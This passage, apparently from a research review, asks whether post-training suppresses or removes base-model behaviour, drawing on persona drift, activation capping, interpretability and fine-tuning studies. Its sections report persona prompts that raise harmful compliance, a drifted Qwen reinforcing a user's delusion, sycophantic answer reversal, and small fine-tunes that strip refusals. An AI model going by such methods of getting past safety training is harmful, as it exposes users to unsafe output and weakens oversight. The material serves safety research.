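Models moved furthest from the Assistant when users asked them to reflect on their own nature, demanded descriptions of inner experience, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models close to the Assistant and could bring back one that had drifted. In one test, a first message made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

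### Harmful replies and activation capping

Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts harm. They gave the models role prompts, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request, using 2,750 different first turns and 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

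The correlation between a reply's distance from the Assistant end and the harmfulness of the next reply is moderate, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. Replies close to the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The character also matters, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies. The prompts assigned these roles, so the correlation may differ when a model drifts without being told to.

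Activation capping is a way of holding a model in place. At each token, in selected layers, it replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed, so this version sets a floor rather than a ceiling, despite the name. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum in the formula is zero, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which moves the position up to 5.

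The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their original responses, roughly the position of the average Assistant response. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested both models on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with a persona likely to comply. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

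Without capping, these prompts drew harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful requests alone. Capping would reduce a success rate of 80% to about 32%, so many harmful replies remained. The researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so capping could help less on new ones.

Capping also can't correct every change that shows up on the axis. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-32B on different pictures of the social world. All four moved away from the original model along the axis, but capping did not affect how strongly they endorsed the pictures they had learned. The movement was apparently a side effect of the training rather than the cause of their endorsement.

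An axis built in English may also fit some other languages poorly. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used a simpler vector for the Assistant in each language, contrasting it with only five roles from the far end of the axis. The cosine similarity to the English vector, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. A monitor calibrated on English conversations could therefore misjudge drift in other languages.

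### What models fall back to

In one of Lu and colleagues' transcripts, Qwen drifted as a simulated user kept insisting that it was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first. By the end, the user's family had become worried, and Qwen was assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen hedged throughout and did not reinforce the delusion.

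Qwen's uncapped replies were harmful, but it still answered each message and followed the conversation, so the replies don't look like base-model text. The simplest description is that Qwen had become another character, a devoted companion with a discovery to share.

Models that lose an assigned character usually drift toward the Assistant rather than toward base-model behavior. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven post-trained models personas such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, then ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. As a conversation went on, the models' knowledge and style fitted the persona less well. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved from the character's traits toward those of the same model with no persona. The models also refused more unsafe requests, approaching the level of the model without a persona.

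Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe this as reversion to default behavior. However, the default is the Assistant, so this is nearly the opposite of reversion to a base model. Post-training seems to provide the state the model returns to when a temporary instruction loses its influence.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, examined a more sudden case. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and began referring to Paul as someone else. It had just handled a series of automated "heartbeat" messages, which checked whether it had anything to do. The repetition may have weakened the persona.

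A software error caused the failure. The program supplied Paul's description in the system prompt only on the first turn of each session, although the earlier conversation remained in the context. Fraile Navarro could not reproduce the failure in any of 46 tests that supplied the description on every turn, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word. When he left it out as the program had, 37 of 40 sessions failed.

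The content of the context affected the failure rate more than the number of turns did. The number of repeated messages made no clear difference, as all 10 sessions with a single heartbeat failed and so did all 10 with fifteen. Another 20 sessions without the description replaced the heartbeat before the test with a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, and none failed.

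The agents that lost the persona identified themselves as Claude. In one test, ten agents replied normally to a greeting that didn't use Paul's name, but all ten said they were Claude when asked who they were. In some of the failures, mostly after a single heartbeat, the agent gave only the standard acknowledgment it had been giving to heartbeats. These agents seem to have copied a pattern from earlier in the conversation. None of the failures that Fraile Navarro describes resembles a web page or another document from pretraining.

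His experiment can't show that the return to Claude came entirely from post-training, because the remaining part of the system prompt was over 27,000 characters long and could have helped to establish the identity. But the model clearly still had a persona after losing the first one.

### Attractor states

When two copies of a model talk to each other with no task, the conversation often settles into a recurring kind of text, which researchers call an attractor state. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which copies of Claude moved toward gratitude, meditation and strings of symbols. Such endings can look like a breakdown of the model's usual behavior, so they are a plausible place to look for base-model behavior.

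In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn discussions of controversial topics and mapped each reply by its meaning. Conversations started in a shared region and moved to different regions depending on the model. This also happened when they assigned no sides to argue, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

The numerical test for separate regions is weaker than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbor by the first model's spread, and a ratio above 1 is taken as evidence of separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models, so the ratio always exceeds 1. Two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would have a ratio of 2, and four of the eight models had ratios below that.

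The models' styles provide better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next-highest model scored 0.12. The models also influenced each other unequally. On a scale from 0 (a model stays at its usual endpoint) to 1 (it reaches its partner's), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27.

Different models drift toward different endpoints, which fits poorly with a return to pretraining text. Developers train on much of the same web text, so models that had all reverted to it might be expected to become more alike. Habits such as commenting on the conversation also look more like traits of particular assistants than features of that text. But Ko and Geiping compared only post-trained models, so their results can't rule out that differences between the base models contributed.

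Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found spiritual bliss in four of seven models during 60-message conversations. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached it before the halfway point and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

One of their results resembles reversion, although it combines measurements from different models. On a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers mostly within the human range, while its instruct version scored lower on three of the four scales. Across six other models, a long conversation raised the scores on all four. Conversation therefore had the opposite effect to the one post-training apparently had on Llama.

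Their safety results are evidence against a return to base behavior. Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B respond safely to harmful requests more often, so reversion should have made the other models less safe. Instead, they responded safely more often after the conversations, although GPT-4.1 nano improved only marginally and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already near the maximum, did not improve. Lopez-Sola and colleagues never tested Llama after a conversation, so they measured the effects of post-training and conversation in different models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may not explain the safety gains. The questionnaire answers may simply reflect the warm tone of the preceding conversation.

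The clearest proposal that attractor states are reversion comes from the online discussion of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. The post's author guessed that a strange enough conversation weakens the chat habits learned in post-training, so base-model behavior reappears. In support, the author said that early fine-tuned versions of OLMo looked much like the base model in these conversations, repeating many tokens, and that later versions were more coherent. The author also thought something more interesting than reversion might be happening.

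A reader's rough measurements give mixed evidence on whether long conversations become less repetitive as post-training proceeds. The reader compressed the conversation files with a standard program, which shrinks repetitive text more. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, files from versions saved during supervised fine-tuning shrank by factors of 17 to 54, compared with 15 to 17 for versions from later stages of training. But the 7-billion-parameter model's conversations became more repetitive during fine-tuning, with the factor rising from 22 early on to 46 at the last version measured. Repetition is also weak evidence of reversion, because post-trained models can get stuck in loops of their own. In many of OLMo's loops, two polite speakers kept saying goodbye.

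The same discussion contains one output that looks more like a base model's. In a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one copy began its message with the label for a human's turn and a note that the conversation had finished. It then wrote as a human facilitator who had been playing the other side. Base models typically continue a transcript with a new speaker in this way. However, the author had seen this only once, and the model answered correctly when asked whether it was a human or Claude.

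### Turns, context length and weakening safeguards

The number of turns and the number of tokens usually rise together, but they can have different effects. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real coding sessions to separate the effects of length from those of content. They compared models mainly on one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied the context at 12 points in this session and asked each model a question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns.

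After the filler, a model would typically say it had no preferences, whereas after the real session it might choose Python. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it fitted the expected assistant manner. In 17 of 23 models, the average score over the session was at least 0.30 points lower with the real context than with filler.

The filler results rule out length alone as the explanation, at least for contexts of about 30,000 characters, the usual size in this test. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterward instead of building up. Replacing the early part of a session with a summary, as coding agents do when they run out of context space, made almost no difference. Text from unrelated or shuffled sessions had about the same effect as the actual session.

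The size of this drift is uncertain. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge's scores changed by an average of 0.165 points, but some other judges' scores moved in the opposite direction, and the combined estimate was only about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models changed most. In tests of newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

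This change also doesn't look much like reversion. The models still scored nearly perfectly on questions about their identity, and only their manner and stated preferences shifted. A single reminder of how the assistant should behave restored the usual manner in nearly every model. Ding and colleagues think the reminder works as a general reset, because it also helped models that had barely drifted.

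In its August 2025 post "Helping people when they need it most", OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, giving an answer that went against its safeguards.

The statement describes a real failure but does not identify length as the cause. Lu and colleagues saw the most drift in conversations like those of a person who talks to a chatbot about a crisis for hours. Long conversations about other topics can have the opposite effect, as in the persona experiments, where refusals rose. A long run of planted harmful replies does weaken safeguards, but its content contributes as well as its length. Testing a developer's safeguards only in short chats, or only in long chats about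 topics such as recipes, would miss the problem.

### Distance from the base model

None of these studies measures how far a post-trained model is from its paired base model at each turn.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in method. It measured the KL divergence at every turn between a test model and a reference model given the same conversation. The divergence leveled off instead of growing, and reminders of the goal usually lowered it. But the reference was GPT-4.1, a separate assistant. In a writing task, Llama 3.1 8B settled at a divergence of about 17.5, roughly ten times the highest value reported between Llama 3.1 8B and its base model on harmful answers. Most of the 17.5 probably reflects the difference between two unrelated models rather than drift.

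Researchers who study assigned characters often measure drift from the character itself. *SPASM* (2026), for instance, measures how far the meaning of a simulated person's answers moves from that person's first answers.

| Study | What drift is measured against |
|---|---|
| Li, Liu and colleagues | The model's system prompt |
| Lu and colleagues | The default Assistant's average activations |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | The assigned character, and the same model without it |
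| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1's probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues | The same model after meaningless filler |
| *SPASM* | The simulated person's first answers |

Lin and colleagues did use paired base models, but they followed the tokens of single replies rather than the turns of a conversation.

The missing experiment could be run on Gemma 2 27B, whose base version is public. Researchers could give the base and post-trained versions the same therapy-like conversation and calculate the divergence between them on each reply. A fall in divergence from the first turn to the fifteenth wouldn't be enough to show reversion, because the base model also picks up the assistant's manner from the text so far. Researchers would also need to compare the result with a coding conversation of the same length, in which the post-trained model stays in its usual range. If the divergence fell much further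 in the therapy-like conversation, the post-trained model would be moving toward its base model as well as away from the Assistant.

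## Evidence from the models' internal representations

The removal reading predicts that post-training destroys the parts of the network that produce a behavior, while the suppression and selection readings predict that those parts survive. Researchers can test this by comparing the internal representations of a post-trained model with those of its base model.

Studies of models' internal representations have mostly found that the base model's mechanisms are still present after post-training. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't remove them entirely, but it doesn't settle how much post-training changes the way the model uses them.

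### Reading a chat model with its base model's features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and many match a recognizable concept, such as sarcasm or secrecy.

If an autoencoder trained on a base model also works on the post-trained model, the two models must represent much of the same information in the same way. To test this, researchers replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an autoencoder trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in that model and 0.886 in its chat version. But the test averaged the loss over 409,000 tokens of web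 text, so a new feature that is active only when the model refuses a request would barely affect the result.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on a Gemma base model with copies trained further on conversations. Both did about equally well on the usual loss measures, but the copies better approximated the direction in the activations associated with refusal. The cosine similarity between the true direction and the approximation was 0.98 for the copies and 0.86 for the originals, which means the copies missed 4% of the direction's squared length and the originals missed about 26%. Most, but not all, of the refusal direction can therefore be built from features that predate post-training.

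Features from pretraining can also control behavior that a model learns much later. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to post-trained versions, some of which had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature that most strongly controlled the harmful behavior also responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned in pretraining, as the selection reading predicts.

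Marks and colleagues caution that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned in post-training. If so, researchers would tend to find the reused features and overestimate their share.

### Features found only in the chat model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. It learns one set of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. Leaving out a constant term,

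base activations ≈ Σ f(j) × d_base(j),

chat activations ≈ Σ f(j) × d_chat(j),

where f(j) is how active feature j is on a given text. If d_base(j) has a length close to zero, the feature helps to describe only the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard method, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, found 3,176 features (4.3% of the total) that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most were false positives. The method penalizes long directions during training, which can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature. It can also split one shared concept into separate "base" and "chat" features without increasing the training loss.

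To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposed chat feature explained the base model's activations. About two-thirds of the 3,176 features explained the base model's activations at least 60% as strongly as the chat model's. The researchers found 134 chat-only features with a revised crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their length. Only one of these failed the same check.

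Those 134 features are about 0.2% of the total, but the share depends on the cut-off. Counting every feature that is less than 20% as strong in the base model as in the chat model gives 301, or 0.4%. Raising the cut-off to 80% gives 3,269, or 4.4%. The claim that under 1% of features are specific to the chat model therefore holds only for features that are nearly absent from the base model.

Many of the chat-only features represent things an assistant needs to detect. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another to stereotypes. Others respond when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for a reply of a certain length. One feature was more than three times as active for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?", so it seems to mark questions about the model itself.

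### How a few features can affect many replies

A feature's influence depends on when it is active and how the rest of the network uses it. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template's special tokens. Every ordinary conversation contains these tokens, so features active on them can influence every reply, even if they make up a small share of the dictionary.

Minder and colleagues tested this influence with a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. Adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features, about 2% of the total, halved the divergence over nine tokens near the start of the reply. The next 1,588 reduced it by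 only 6%.

Supplying the chat model's activations only at the template tokens worked at least as well as adding the 1,588 features. This supports the view that the template carries much of the signal for assistant behavior, and may help explain why some models act differently without it. But the upper half of the hybrid always came from the chat model, so the experiment doesn't show that a few features could turn a base model into an assistant.

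The count of features also leaves out some of what post-training changed, because no crosscoder reproduces a model's activations perfectly and the part it misses can affect behavior. Over whole replies, supplying the missed part of the chat model's activations brought the hybrid slightly closer to the chat model than supplying all the features did. Near the start of replies, supplying the features worked much better than supplying the missed part, so the features seem to capture how a reply opens better than how it continues.

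The revised crosscoder also favors shared features. Suppose a shared feature would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only feature would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the base model. The crosscoder would favor the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 1.2 rather than 1.0. When Minder and colleagues removed this preference, they got more chat-only candidates, but the number that passed their checks didn't increase. The preference is therefore probably not the main reason they found so few. More seriously, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

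Removal would instead leave features found only in the base model, which Minder and colleagues largely did not explore. They reanalyzed an independent crosscoder for the same two models, in which 98 of 16,384 features (0.6%) were base-only. That crosscoder used the older method, so some of these may also be false positives.

One of their side results fits selection better than removal. In a crosscoder of the older type that they trained, they found 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mostly on different text. Both models thus seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

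### Toxic neurons that training left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe the clearest mechanism for suppression in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They then examined what had happened to the neurons that promote toxic words.

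In simplified form, the part of a layer that contains these neurons computes

output = Σ σ(x · k(i)) × v(i).

Here x is the incoming activation, k(i) is the pattern neuron i responds to, and v(i) is what the neuron adds to the model's activations. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers near zero. For some neurons, v(i) strongly promotes swear words or insults.

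DPO barely changed these vectors. Its many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in x, which made the toxic neurons less active. For example, if the shift lowers x · k(i) from 2 to 0.2, the neuron's activation falls from about 1.95 to 0.12, but the neuron would still promote the same words if something activated it.

Lee and colleagues multiplied k(i) by 10 for seven of the toxic neurons and confirmed that they still worked. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before training, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit, so the training had not removed the ability to write toxic text. Because the researchers changed the weights, the result doesn't show that a prompt could bring the toxicity back. The edit would probably have made the original GPT-2 more toxic as well, so the similar scores don't prove that the model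 had returned to its old way of producing toxic text.

The same pattern appeared in a larger model. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that both supervised fine-tuning and DPO left the toxic regions of Mistral-7B nearly unchanged and shifted activity away from them.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this explanation. Yang and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activation levels those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. DPO had slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout the network, moving a little over half of them away from toxicity and the rest toward it. To reproduce at least 85% of the reduction in every model, Yang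 and colleagues had to adjust all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity.

The old content therefore survived, but DPO did more than bypass a few bad neurons. Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after training. At exactly 0.99, a vector can still have moved sideways by about 14% of its length. Small changes like this across a whole network can add up to a large change in behavior.

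Opposing neurons also make individual contributions harder to measure. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four instruct models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect, while others opposed them. As the researchers weakened the main signal, the other neurons opposed it less and eventually supported it. Switching off a component can therefore make it seem less important than it was. The base models responded the same way, so post-training didn't create this balance.

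### Thin layers and the refusal direction

In an influential 2023 study, Jain, Kirk and colleagues described fine-tuning as a thin layer over abilities that the model retains. They fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and found what they called "wrappers", which Yang and colleagues describe as localized weight changes in later layers. Lee and colleagues instead found changes spread across the network, and suggest that the KL penalty may explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this penalty and can make large changes in one place.

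The crosscoder results from 2025 support the idea that narrow training adds little. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma's chat version with a version trained further on medical text, and a small reasoning model with a version given more reinforcement learning. The revised crosscoder found no features unique to the further-trained model in either pair. But both pairs started from models that were already post-trained, so this result provides little evidence about the larger step from a base model to an assistant.

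In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that refusal depends on a single direction in a chat model's activations, though refusal no longer seems that simple. If it did depend on one direction, a model could recognize that a request was harmful and still answer it whenever that direction was inactive. This would fit the finding that probes can still detect harm late in a reply that the model has not stopped writing.

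Minder and colleagues later found several refusal features with different triggers, which complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. Their feature for stereotypes was strongly active on an insult to French people but inactive on a question about building a bomb. The two findings are compatible, because several such features could still feed into one direction that produces the refusal. The autoencoder results suggest that post-training builds this direction largely from features the base model already had, along with some new ones.

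### A mechanism that post-training amplifies

Post-training can also strengthen tendencies already in the base model, rather than suppress or remove them. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that it did this to the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and kept the questions it answered correctly only without the opinion. Then, one at a time, they copied the output of each attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, from the run without the opinion into the run with it. They scored the effect of each copy, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the copy fully restored the model's original preference.

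Some attention heads in the first 17 layers carried the user's opinion, while heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Copying the outputs of four early heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. To test whether these heads merely copy the letter the user mentioned, the researchers described the wrong answer without using any of its words, and 8 of the 10 strongest heads stayed the same.

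They then repeated the analysis on the base model. It has no chat template, so they gave it plain text, and for both models they stated the wrong answer as a bare fact.

| Comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads among the ten strongest in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
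| Average effect of the ten strongest, instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Slope of instruct effects against base effects, all heads | 1.33 | 1.01 |

The mechanism thus exists before post-training. Post-training leaves the late heads almost unchanged but more than doubles the average effect of the strongest early heads. This fits poorly with the idea that post-training adds a thin layer of changes near the end of the network.

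The doubling probably overstates the general change, because the researchers chose the ten early heads for their strength in the instruct model, which favors heads whose effects had grown. Across all early heads, the slope of 1.33 suggests a smaller increase. The instruct model also received prompts in its chat template while the base model received plain text, so the format may account for some of the difference. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

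This result is compatible with the earlier finding that the tendency to abandon an answer under pushback comes from post-training, because a mechanism can be too weak to change many answers until training strengthens it. The two studies may also concern different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of heads was responsible when the user only expressed doubt without naming another answer, and their comparison with the base model didn't cover those heads.

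Amplification may be fairly common. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues noticed that features shared by the base and chat models tended to be stronger in the chat model. Amplification also means that if some input made the Llama instruct model revert to processing a user's opinion as its base model does, the opinion should have less influence on the answer, but still some.

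## Evidence from undoing post-training by further training

A small amount of further training can undo much of what post-training did to a model. If a few examples can restore a base-model behavior, the behavior was probably still in the weights, because a few examples contain too little information to teach it from scratch. The behavior should therefore return quickly if post-training works by suppression or selection, and slowly if it works by removal.

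The weakness of this argument is that a model that writes harmful answers after training on harmful answers may have learned a new behavior rather than recovered an old one. Two comparisons would help tell which happened, but most studies make neither. Researchers could compare the retrained model with its own base model. If the old behavior has returned, the two should write similar things at similar rates, including on subjects the new examples didn't cover. Researchers could also give the same training to a model that never had the behavior, for example because its developers had filtered the relevant text out of its pretraining data. If that model learned just as fast, speed would not be evidence that any of the old behavior had survived post-training.

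### How quickly refusals disappear

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before this training, the model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of their test requests. The rate was 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The first few tokens of the answers produced the largest gradients, and at those positions the model's predictions also moved furthest from the original chat model's, as shallow alignment predicts. Qi and colleagues also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the predictions for the first few tokens can change, and it made safety training last longer under this kind of attack. This result is better evidence than the gradients alone that the early tokens matter.

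The 100 training examples don't contain answers to 330 test requests, so most of the knowledge in the model's harmful answers must have survived from earlier training. It is less clear whether the model returned to its base model's behavior, since it scored 87.9%, well above the base model's 68.6% in the earlier test without a supplied opening. The settings may have differed, because the chat model scored 0% in that test and 1.5% in this one, but the gap between the retrained model and the base model is large. The retrained model probably still answered questions as an assistant does and had mainly lost the habit of refusing.

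### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that a model resists being moved away from its pretraining distribution and returns to it with much less training than it took to move it.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. With a suitable code, the number of bits needed to store a text is

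length(x) = Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | earlier tokens).

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The total number of bits for a dataset is, apart from the units, the loss that pretraining minimizes, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

Ji and colleagues then consider a model that compresses three datasets together: a large pretraining set, a smaller post-training set, and a very small third set that disturbs the model. They prove that as the third dataset grows, compression of the other two gets worse at rates inversely proportional to their sizes, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data would deteriorate roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined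 end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and later data often has more influence than its share of the total. Tice and colleagues, for instance, got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training. So the amount of data can't be the only thing that determines which behavior the model ends up with. Ji and colleagues list the proof's assumption about how probability is distributed across the texts in each dataset as its main theoretical limitation.

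Their experiments test the two parts of elasticity separately. To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved three checkpoints during training. They then trained later checkpoints on responses written by earlier ones (backward) and earlier checkpoints on responses written by later ones (forward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B trained on general instructions, the loss between the first and third checkpoints was 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward.

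The lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that going backward is easier. At the start of training, the expected loss on text that another model has written is

loss = entropy of the writer + KL(writer‖model).

Only the second term measures how much the model has to change. If the earlier checkpoints produced more predictable text, that alone would lower the backward loss. The earliest checkpoint had already received a third of the fine-tuning, so none of these comparisons measures a return to the base model.

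To test for rebound, researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the second and then leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

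Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall in scores as a return toward the pretraining distribution, and the leveling-off as a sign that the model is close to it. But they measured sentiment and safety, not distance from the base model, and scores also level off when a model has learned what the new examples teach. The models with more positive training also ended up with worse scores than the others. A pull toward a shared starting point would explain why the scores converge, but not obviously why they cross.

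### A rival explanation of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that doesn't depend on the amount of pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning makes the largest updates on tokens the model gives low probability, so when a model gives its new behavior very high probability, any example that contradicts that behavior produces a large update.

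In the simplest version of their theory, where training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others, the rebound is

−P(safe) × Σ a(i)² + P(unsafe) × Σ b(i)².

Here a(i) is the probability of token i when the reply turns out safe, and b(i) is its probability when the reply turns out unsafe. A negative result means a push away from safety. The sums of squares are large when a model starts its replies in only a few ways.

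Suppose a model is safe 95% of the time, always starts safe replies with the same token, and starts unsafe replies with one of ten equally likely tokens. The rebound is −0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about −0.95. If its safe replies also started with one of ten equally likely tokens, the rebound would be about −0.09.

Huang and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B brief instruction training, then training them on four sets of safe replies that ranged from a fixed template to many different styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost it faster in a second round of training, even when that round used ordinary instructions instead of harmful replies. The experiments don't measure the forces themselves, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it.

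They also found that rebound works in both directions. Models trained to be broadly misaligned returned to normal after a few steps of training on benign replies, much as safe models became unsafe. This alone doesn't refute elasticity, because those models were benign before they were trained to be misaligned.

A better objection is that the retrained models didn't fully return to their original state. Huang and colleagues picked retrained versions of Gemma-2-2B whose behavior had returned to its original level and measured the probability they gave to the earlier safety data. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the original model, −1.152 for a model retrained after 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 for one retrained after 1,024 steps. In the last case, each token of the safety data was still about 40% more probable, in the geometric mean, than under the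 original model. The reversal training used similar text, which may account for some of the rise, but this less easily explains why the probability rose with the length of the earlier safety training.

These traces affected later learning. When Huang and colleagues repeated the original training, models that had received more of it the first time learned faster, although all of them started from about the same score. This comes close to the missing comparison with a model that never had the behavior, and it supports the general view that fast relearning is a sign of something left in the weights. However, the behavior they tested had been installed by fine-tuning, and they say that their theory doesn't cover pretraining.

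### gpt-oss-20b-base

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, but not those of its base model. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a retrained version called gpt-oss-20b-base, the most direct attempt to turn a post-trained model back into a base model.

Morris had first tried to get base-model text with prompts, which didn't work. VentureBeat (2025) reports that he then trained a low-rank adapter on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. An adapter of this kind leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

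W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and B and A share an inner dimension of 10, training adjusts only 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Morris changed only three layers, using an adapter with about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's total.

The retrained model continues ordinary text and no longer reasons step by step by default. It also writes things that the original refuses to write. In short tests, it reproduced passages word for word from three of six books.

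The book passages are the best evidence that something from pretraining survived post-training. The 20,000 web documents used to train the adapter are unlikely to have contained the right passages from half of the books Morris happened to try, so the model must have memorized most of that text earlier. But VentureBeat doesn't report whether the original gpt-oss-20b could also complete the passages, so the adapter may not have been what made them accessible.

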